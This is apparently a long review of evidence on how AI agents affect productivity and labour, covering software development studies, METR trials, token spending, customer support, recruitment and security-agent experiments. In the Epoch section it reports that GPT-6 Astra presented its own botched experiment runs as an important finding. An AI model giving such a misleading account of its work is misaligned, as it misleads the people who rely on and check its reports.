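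Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, writes that Ford let veteran engineers go, gave their quality checks to automated systems and then put 350 engineers back on the work. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had "mistakenly" thought that introducing AI and feeding it the design requirements would produce a high-quality product. But Illingworth says only some of the 350 were former employees, and Bussewitz reports that Ford said it had "hired or promoted" them. Ford still credits AI with an important part of its gains in quality. The episode better fits the view that agents and experts depend on each other than the view that agents replace workers or that Ford returned to its old way of working.

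Nobody knows how common such reversals are. Bussewitz quotes the staffing firm Robert Half, whose clients report cutting jobs and then hiring people to do the same or similar work, but a staffing firm earns money when companies hire.

IBM's case suggests that an automation rate is limited evidence about a company's total hiring. Illingworth writes that IBM's human-resources agent answers 94% of employees' queries and that the company is tripling its graduate hiring. If human-resources staff only answered queries, the number of queries would have to grow almost seventeenfold to keep them all busy. But graduates can work anywhere in the company, so IBM could shrink its human-resources department and still hire more graduates than before.

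## What agents have done to output in software development

Software development has more evidence on how agents affect output than any other field, because programmers started using agents early and their work leaves dated records that researchers can count.

### What the records count

GitHub logs every change to the projects that developers keep there. A developer saves a set of related changes as a commit, which others can inspect or undo. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main version of the project. Developers periodically publish a release, a numbered version for people to install.

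Lines of code, commits and newly opened pull requests measure activity. Merged pull requests are slightly more informative because someone has accepted the work. Counts of releases and new apps measure finished products, although a release can be anything from a new program to a one-line fix. Value to users is harder to observe, so researchers mostly have to infer it from downloads and ratings.

### Assistants and agents compared by the same method

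In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used GitHub Copilot to compare three generations of coding tools across more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Autocomplete, an assistant, suggests code as the developer types. A "sync" agent edits files and runs tests while the developer watches and approves the changes. An "async" agent works on a task alone and submits a pull request. Some products, including Claude Code and Codex, can work as either kind of agent, so the two kinds differ mainly in how closely the developer supervises them.

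Developers tend to try new tools when they are busy, so comparing their output before and after adoption would overstate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active at the same point one year earlier. They went back a year because many developers who appeared not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately. The autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025.

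The table gives the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed. The last column adds up the unrounded effects.

| Weekly output per developer | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Agents working alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
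| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | 30% |

The paper puts the cumulative gain in commits at about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when supervised agents are added, and 180% when agents working alone are added too. The gain shrinks to about 50% for projects and 30% for releases. Even the 50% figure measures activity, because it counts the projects a developer contributed to in a week, whether or not anyone finished them. Agents working alone can't publish a release, so the paper doesn't estimate their separate effect on releases.

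These figures average each developer's percentage change, so a person who makes one commit a fortnight counts as much as one who makes twenty a week. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter 62% more. An employer would care more about the change in total commits. Weighting each quarter by its earlier output gives a rise in total commits of about 70% for supervised agents, instead of 109%, and just over 100% for all three generations, instead of 180%.

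The study also measures output per week, not per hour. Some developers may enjoy working with an agent and so spend more evenings on their projects, which would increase commits without making anyone more productive.

Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis with two products that contain no AI to check whether adopting any new tool would produce similar results. The products were GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages programs so that they run on different computers. Commits jumped after developers adopted either product but soon fell back. They settled 14% above the earlier level for GitHub Pro, which the researchers treat as no lasting effect, and 23% above it for Docker. Docker may itself help developers, so 23% probably overstates the bias. Subtracting all of it would still leave supervised agents with a gain of more than 80%. Subtracting GitHub Pro's 14% from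 the autocomplete result leaves 22%, close to the 26% that earlier field experiments found.

Better models seem to have increased the gains. Among developers who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits declined and levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The effect did not rise this way among the 2022 autocomplete users, whose model didn't change during the study. The developer data end in March 2026, so they don't cover the stronger models released since.

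### Why less reaches a release

The paper explains the shrinkage with the bottleneck formula described earlier. Lines of code become files, files become commits, and so on up to releases. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Demirer and colleagues chose the two values in the formula that best reproduced the autocomplete results. The first, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. The second, 0.75, means that a 1% increase in one stage's output initially raises the next stage's output by 0.75%.

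With these values, the 228% increase in code would be expected to produce 54% more files, 30% more commits and 9% more releases. The measured increases were 51%, 36% and 10%. With the same values, a tool that wrote unlimited code but helped with nothing else would raise releases by only about 9.5%. If that is right, autocomplete had delivered nearly all the benefit of faster code-writing by 2022.

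Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice that limit. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help with later stages, such as preparing commits and pull requests. The bottleneck can therefore move as agents take on more of the process.

Demirer and colleagues treat the 0.25 estimate as suggestive and call the model "highly stylized." The estimate comes from fitting two numbers to five results for autocomplete users, with no data on agents, and assuming that every stage works the same way.

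The release figures might also be low for other reasons. AI tends to write wordier code, which inflates the number of lines but can't explain why releases rise less than commits. Some projects publish on a fixed schedule, so a faster team would put more into each release without publishing more often. The paper also has to leave out developers who published nothing in the eleven weeks before adoption, because a percentage change can't be calculated from zero. This excludes roughly seven in eight agent users, including anyone who published a first release with an agent's help.

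Results also differ between products. Claude Code users published 29% more releases. The increases were 1.3% for GitHub's supervised agent and 0.2% for supervised use of Codex, neither distinguishable from zero. The people who chose Claude Code may have been more skilled, so the difference doesn't prove that it is the better product.

The slow later stages of software development won't necessarily provide work for everyone who used to write code. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* summarises the advice that follows from the study, which is to make teams smaller and put the resources saved into merging, releasing and maintaining software. A firm could retrain its programmers for that work or hire other people to do it.

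### More apps without more use

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether the extra code was reaching the public. Apple's store added 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps in Google's Android store had long been declining, but the decline stopped at about 42,000 a month in January 2025 and the number recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

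But people didn't use new software more. The paper adds up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly flat for iPhone and Android apps and kept falling for Chrome extensions. The share of new iPhone apps that got fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. For Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

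Demirer and colleagues go too far in taking these rising shares as evidence that the extra apps aren't giving people better matches for their tastes. Suppose monthly releases rise from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share that find at least a small audience falls from 21% to 14%. The number of new apps with an audience would still rise, from 8,400 to 11,200. Some users could be better off with a more suitable app even if total downloads stay the same.

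The figures make a large increase in the use of new apps unlikely. The additional apps may be poor, or good ones may be hard to find among so many, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Three months is also a short time for an app to become known.

App stores leave out software that companies build for their own staff and most of the software they sell to other companies. This is probably the most important limit the paper acknowledges, since many buyers of coding agents would look for their return in such software. The developer data have a similar gap because they cover only public projects. In November 2025, public records identified 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, although they captured 73% of those people's use of it.

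### Trials that ran out of volunteers

In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a much smaller study with a stronger design. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Economists expected AI to shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine-learning experts expected 38%, according to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Instead, tasks took 19% longer with AI (plausible range 2% to 39%), though the developers thought AI had made them faster.

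The result is now mainly of historical interest because it describes the tools of February to June 2025, but it is still a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of the time they save. It doesn't directly contradict the GitHub study, because METR timed developers who knew their code thoroughly on individual tasks, while Demirer and colleagues counted the weekly output of a much broader group.

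METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no change, and METR considers the results unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

More developers than before refused to take part in METR's study because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

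Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to two hours each and doesn't help with the rest, so it reduces the total from 100 hours to 76. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the researchers see only the other seven and conclude that AI saves no time.

Agents also make working time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so it was unclear how many hours to count toward the first task. A method designed for assistants doesn't work here, because an agent's main benefit may be that the person can do other work in the meantime.

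METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. It raises the estimated speed-up from 6% to 20%, using assumptions chosen to favor a high estimate. The refusals show that these developers value the tools, since they were turning down paid work on tasks they had chosen themselves, but some may value the tools for making work more pleasant rather than faster.

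METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, avoids most of these problems by giving everyone AI and setting the task for them. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This shows how quickly the tools are improving, but not how much faster people are with AI than without it. The task also has an unusually clear measure of success, so its results are easier to check than those of most work.

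### Paying for merged work and paying for tokens

In a 2026 study, Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, compared the output of companies using Cursor, a programming product, before and after agents arrived. After Cursor made its agent the default way of working, companies that were already customers merged 39% more pull requests than trends at companies without Cursor would suggest, according to *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary by Schulz on Cursor's own website.

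The extra work doesn't seem to have been worse. Developers reversed merged changes about as often as before, and the average merged request was no smaller. Merged requests are better evidence of useful output than commits because colleagues have accepted the work. However, early adopters of Copilot were already hiring more than other firms, and Cursor's early customers may have been growing faster anyway.

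Senior developers accepted the agent's changes more often than junior developers did, while juniors were more likely to accept code from Cursor's autocomplete. Seniors may be better at giving instructions, or quicker to see whether an answer is right. Either would help explain the weaker demand for junior programmers in the hiring studies.

These findings don't show what the additional output costs. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) compared token use with commits for 404 engineers at JetBrains, a company that sells programming tools, over five weeks from the end of June 2026. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens, they made only about 10% more commits. In a week with ten times as many tokens, they made about 35% more, with a plausible range of 7% to 109%.

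Suppose an engineer makes eight commits in a week and uses $500 of tokens. By the study's estimate, doubling the spending to $1,000 would add about three quarters of a commit. The average cost at $500 is about $63 a commit, but each additional commit costs more than $650. A company that only divides its token bill by its commits would miss this higher cost.

A company can't use the calculation to predict what would happen if it doubled everyone's token budget, because engineers chose how many tokens to use and may have used more in weeks when the work was harder. Commits also leave out much of what they used agents for. In an anonymous survey at the company, technical staff who evaluated a coding agent reported using it for something other than coding in 89% of cases. Those uses included data analysis, research and planning.

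Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to two fifths of token spending doesn't vary with the week's commits. Some of that spending may be waste, but some paid for prototypes and for finding out that an idea wouldn't work. In 59% of evaluations, staff said the agent had produced "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". The median respondent reported saving ten hours in the past week. METR's first trial is a reason to treat that figure with some caution.

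Part of the burden falls on colleagues. Of the employees who answered the question, 55% had dealt with other people's material that they suspected AI had written, and dealing with it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. Among technical staff who evaluated coding agents, 31% said the agents made their work more mentally tiring, while 51% said the opposite.

Some employers nevertheless treat token use as a sign of productivity. Agarwal and colleagues cite minimum monthly spending targets at Salesforce and a dashboard at Meta on which employees competed to use the most tokens. They also describe a study of another company that ordered its developers to merge twice as many pull requests. Merged pull requests rose 2.09-fold, but spending on AI rose at least twentyfold. A target based on tokens would be even easier to meet without producing anything useful, since an engineer can leave an agent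 running.

### How often agents finish OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports how often agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working unaided in October completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

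OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The success rates would overstate the agents' progress if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit agents, or understate it if they began delegating harder ones. Success also varies greatly with the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

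These rates measure finished tasks, so they are closer than a count of commits to what a buyer of agents pays for. They don't measure how much better or faster the research became. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed a person to step in at least once. Researchers rarely delegated high-level planning. An agent that needs one correction halfway through may still save most of a day, but someone has to be available to make that correction.

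The value of agent use is already comparable with salaries. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher's use of agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62% in a month. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000 a year on top of the researcher's pay, although the computing presumably costs OpenAI less than its list price. In response to a hypothetical question, the median researcher was willing to lose 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power to keep the most advanced coding agents.

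## What is known and unknown about agents in other work

Researchers who study programmers can count public commits and releases. Support desks, recruitment firms and marketing departments keep no similar public records, so researchers who study them must get access from employers or set the tasks themselves. They have still run some good experiments, but in most of them the AI helped a person who finished the task. A buyer can learn little from those results about an agent that finishes the task alone.

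### Customer support

The best-known result is about an AI assistant. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support workers who got access to the assistant at different times. With access, they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced workers improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

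In a study of thousands of workers, those with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour, which means they would need about 13% fewer hours for the same questions. For the support desk described earlier, where people answer 10,000 questions a month for $50,000, that would save about $6,500 before paying for the assistant. An agent that settled 6,000 of the questions at Fin's price would save about $24,000, but that resolution rate is an assumption.

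Nobody can derive an agent's value from an assistant's, or the reverse, because an assistant's value depends on how much faster a person works, while an agent's depends on how many questions never reach a person and how hard the remaining ones are. The assistant in the study helped most with relatively rare problems, which an agent would probably hand back to a person.

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, has hosted two experiments that are easy to confuse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which Alibaba gave an assistant to randomly selected support workers. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, and the worker could use, change or ignore the text. Workers with the assistant finished chats sooner and got better ratings, but their customers were about as likely as other workers' customers to return with the same problem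 within three days. For the fifth of workers with the best earlier ratings, using the assistant lowered ratings and led more customers to return. These workers were handling several chats at once, and the assistant seems to have led them to leave each one unattended for longer. Two of the paper's six authors work for Alibaba.

A company that looked only at the ratings would have wrongly concluded that the assistant solved more problems. Companies could make the same mistake with agents, especially if the vendor charges for customers who seem satisfied.

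The other experiment, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), comes closer to testing an agent. The AI resolves eligible chats itself while a support worker supervises. The experiment is large, with 647 workers and 680,676 chats, but it tests the agent and its supervisor together. It can't show what would happen if Alibaba removed the supervisor or gave the agent ineligible chats.

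Researchers studying unattended agents may have to rely on figures from other sources. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which simulates changes to call centres, had to assume that an AI voice agent resolves 14% to 36% of calls without staff, a range from a 2024 customer survey by the research firm Gartner. Support vendors advertise rates about twice the top of that range. *RehearsalBench* also assumed that the calls an agent can't resolve take staff up to 90 seconds longer.

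Under those assumptions, the agent could either save labour or add to it. Suppose a call normally takes five minutes. An agent that resolves 36% of calls and adds no time to the others cuts staff time by 36%. An agent that resolves 14% and adds 90 seconds to each of the others increases staff time by 12%.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026) compares agents with people more directly, in field tests of Javo, an agent that chats with online shoppers. Javo asked about a shopper's needs before recommending anything in 82% of conversations, compared with 81% for human sales staff and 61% for an agent built on a leading AI model. Shoppers returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% with no agent, so Javo doesn't seem to have talked people into purchases they regretted. A conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

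The shop saves the difference only if it would otherwise have paid someone to chat. If most visitors used to get no help, the shop should compare Javo with no conversation at all, and an agent like this can be worth buying even if it replaces no one. For example, if one conversation in a hundred leads to an extra sale with a profit of $10, Javo brings in an average of 10 cents per conversation and costs 6 cents, while a human seller would lose the shop $3.30 per conversation.

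### Job interviews

Recruitment provides some of the strongest evidence on an agent that does a whole task. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that had human recruiters interview some applicants and an AI voice agent interview others, and let a third group choose. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire, so the agent completed the interview but not the rest of the hiring.

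ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) reports that the firm was PSG Global Solutions, which used its own AI interviewer. The firm received 70,884 applications for 48 postings, all for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The main comparison between AI and human interviewers covers 53,660 of those applications.

Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get a job offer, which professional recruiters had not expected. The number who started work rose by 18%, and the number still employed after 30 days rose by 17%, so the additional recruits were no quicker to leave.

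The saving in labour is less clear. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes of an AI interview as those of a human one. If a human interview takes 15 minutes and its review takes 5, using the AI cuts the recruiter's time from 20 minutes to the 10 needed for the longer review. A buyer who overlooked the longer review would expect it to fall to 5. If the review used to take as long as the interview, the AI would save the recruiter no time. Technical glitches also disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews.

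The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that findings from a study of one provider, one labour market and one kind of job may not apply elsewhere. Much of a customer service job is talking to strangers, so a spoken interview may reveal more about applicants for that job than about accountants. Staying for a month is also only a rough sign that someone is good at the job.

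### Working beside an AI

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI on adverts for a think tank's annual report. The AI could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. It could do everything its human partner could except submit the advert, so a person finished every task.

The mixed teams produced 50% more adverts per worker, but a mixed team has only one worker. If two people together make 20 adverts, or 10 each, a person with an AI makes 15. The AI therefore adds about half as much as a human partner would, though it probably costs far less than half a wage. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much better an AI is than no partner.

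The mixed teams wrote better text but chose worse images, and their adverts were more alike. Ju and Aral then ran the adverts on the social network X, where people saw them almost five million times. Overall, adverts from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. A company paying for this work would have got more adverts for the same wages, with no clear gain in how well each one performed.

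In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave work tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who did them either without AI or with one of thirteen AI models. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable task, so their base earnings per minute measure how fast they worked. AI raised these earnings by $0.83 per minute on tasks that mainly required analysis or writing, but by only $0.18 per minute on tasks Merali calls "agentic", such as making a project timetable in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for the research.

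The $0.18 gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Its p-value of 0.48 implies a plausible range from a loss of about 30 cents to a gain of nearly 70 cents, so the experiment can't rule out a useful gain either.

No agent took part in this study, so the result doesn't show that agents save little time. Participants had an ordinary text chatbot with limited access to tools, and they had to make the timetable and send the email themselves. Merali acknowledges that the design may understate what AI can do on these tasks. The result fits the bottleneck argument well, because even when a chatbot writes instantly, a person still has to carry out the remaining steps.

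Merali also found evidence more favorable to agents. The output of models working without people improved with the amount of computing used to train them, but when people used those models, the quality of the finished work stayed about the same from one generation to the next. People may have stopped improving the work once it seemed good enough.

### Letting the agent close cases

Microsoft has run randomised trials of two of its security agents, and in one of them most of the benefit came from work that nobody would check. The Phishing Triage Agent sorts emails that employees have reported as possible fraud. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested it with 167 outside security analysts. One group sorted emails unaided, a second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a third got the emails in the agent's order without knowing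 that AI was involved.

In normal use, the agent closes emails it considers harmless, and analysts see only the rest. Analysts working this way found 6.5 times as many harmful emails per minute. Under less favourable assumptions about the agent's accuracy and the share of harmful emails, the figure was 3.1 times. In both cases, around 83% of the gain came from analysts not reviewing the emails the agent had closed.

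However, analysts with the agent's verdicts still reviewed every email in the trial, and Bono then calculated the result as if the agent had closed the harmless ones. The agent had classified every email in the original sample correctly, so Bono planted some wrong verdicts to see how analysts would react.

The trial's figures can be used to estimate the effect of a less accurate agent. Of 1,000 reported emails, about 118 would be harmful. Analysts working alone catch 79% of these, or about 93, but also raise some 130 false alarms. An agent that recognises 80% of harmful emails would close about 24 of them without an analyst seeing them. Analysts would catch 88% of the rest, or about 83. About ten more harmful emails would get through than with analysts alone, though the trial is too small to rule out chance as the reason for this difference. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on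 how much a successful fraud costs.

Bono concludes that having analysts check the emails the agent closed has little benefit. When the agent wrongly called an email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working unaided. This result should also worry any company that relies on human review to make an agent safe, because it may be paying for checks that catch only about half of the agent's errors.

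The other trial is closer to a test of an assistant, because the agent made suggestions and the freelancers gave the answers. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) reports a trial with 162 freelancers who had experience managing who can sign in to company systems. Those with the agent scored 48% higher and worked 43% faster at the same level of accuracy. On the hardest task, finding missing security rules, the average score rose from 0.15 to 0.46 out of 1. That is a large improvement, but the score is still too low for a company to apply the answers without checking them. All three researchers work for Microsoft, and the company they asked the freelancers to protect was simulated.

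### Attempting whole jobs

Tests in which agents work without a human partner show how often they can finish a job. The Remote Labor Index gives agents freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a professional's. In July 2026 the best agent matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the index began, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

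An agent that fails five times out of six can still be worth trying. Suppose a freelancer charges $300, an agent's attempt costs $10, and checking it takes $20 of the client's time. If the client hires the freelancer whenever the agent fails, trying the agent first saves money if it succeeds more than 10% of the time. At a 2.5% success rate, the client would lose an average of $22.50 per project, and at 15.8% would gain about $17. This assumes that the client can recognise a bad result and isn't in a hurry.

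Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tried to automate its own work. Its first round used six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standard they expect of a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

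An agent that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. A colleague would have to notice the mistake, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusion, which might take longer than doing the work from scratch.

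The result that no model passed any task also understates what AI can do, because the test left out a task that AI could already handle. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### Why the evidence is thin

Several of these studies depend on companies with an interest in the result. Microsoft tested its own products, and PSG supplied both the AI interviewer and the applicants. Random assignment prevents a company from giving its AI the easier cases, but the company can still choose the task and the comparison, and may be able to decide whether to publish. If only vendors with good results publish their trials, readers will see only successes.

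The choice of jobs in a test can also favour agents. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes a test in which Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 attempted 322 jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Upwork included only fixed-price jobs with one milestone and a clearly defined scope, and left out open-ended and complex work. The clients had therefore already worked out what they wanted, which is one part of a job that Liang expects people to keep doing.

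What the AI replaces also matters. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied a voice AI in a field experiment at a large telecommunications company, but the AI replaced recorded phone menus. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent can do the work of the people who answer the phone.

Counts of activity can mislead in other work, as they can in software, where programmers' commits rose much more than their releases. An advertiser needs a few adverts that work, so producing 50% more adverts may add no value. Ju and Aral dealt with this by running the adverts and measuring how people responded. Few studies of office work test the output in this way.

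The formula for the most a buyer should pay includes the agent's success rate, which experiments often measure, and wages, which companies know. It also includes the time people spend on review and the damage from errors that get through. Far fewer studies measure these, although either can turn a saving into a loss.

Effects on profit are harder to detect because they usually require much larger samples. Suppose a support agent raises the share of customers who leave from 2% to 2.5%. In the earlier support desk example, that would cancel a quarter of the saving. By the usual statistical standards, detecting this change would take about 14,000 customers with the agent and 14,000 without. Detecting a rise in the resolution rate from 60% to 65% would take only about 1,500 in each group, and the company would know within days instead of waiting months to see who leaves.

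Some newer trials still don't measure profit. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (Bojinov, 2026) is a registered trial with about 2,000 employees of a large company. It compares agents built with local knowledge, a centrally developed agent and Microsoft's standard Copilot. The main outcome is the quality of the work. Other outcomes include timing and how much people delegate. The company could learn which approach produces the best work, but would still have to estimate how much the better work is worth.

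Trials of unattended agents are rarer still, partly because they are risky. If a company lets an agent close security alerts without human review, one missed attack could do far more harm than the trial's findings are worth. Customer service is a better place to start because mistakes there are usually smaller, and a company can randomly choose which customers reach the agent. It would then need to track both groups for several months, counting refunds, repeat contacts, lost customers and all the staff time spent on each group.

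By then the agent would probably be out of date. Alibaba built its assistant in 2023, but the paper by Ni and colleagues is dated November 2026. Ju and Aral's teams generated images with Dall-E 3, also from 2023. The Remote Labor Index changed sixfold between its launch and July 2026. Old experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often today's agents succeed, but probably a better guide to how people behave around AI, such as how readily they accept a wrong verdict, because people change more slowly than models.

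### National productivity figures

If agents save a lot of labour, official statistics should eventually show it. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour worked in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But nobody can tell from that figure how much agents contributed, because there is no similar economy without agents to compare it with. Output per hour also rises when companies buy better machinery, unproductive firms close, or sales grow faster than firms can hire.

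Even a valuable technology may be hard to detect in economy-wide productivity statistics. Suppose agents halve the human time needed for tasks that make up 2% of all working hours. The same output then takes 1% fewer hours, so productivity rises by about 1%. Spread over four years, that is a quarter of a percentage point a year, which an ordinary change in business conditions could hide. Measured productivity may even fall at first, because the hours staff spend setting up and testing agents count as work before output rises.

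Merali estimates that better AI models could raise American productivity by about 20% over the next decade, or roughly 1.8% a year. If that were already happening in full, it would leave almost none of the 2.1% to other sources of growth, so either most of the gain hasn't arrived yet or the estimate is too high. The estimate extrapolates from tasks of about half an hour that people did with a chatbot, so it could also be too low if agents learn to do much longer tasks by themselves.
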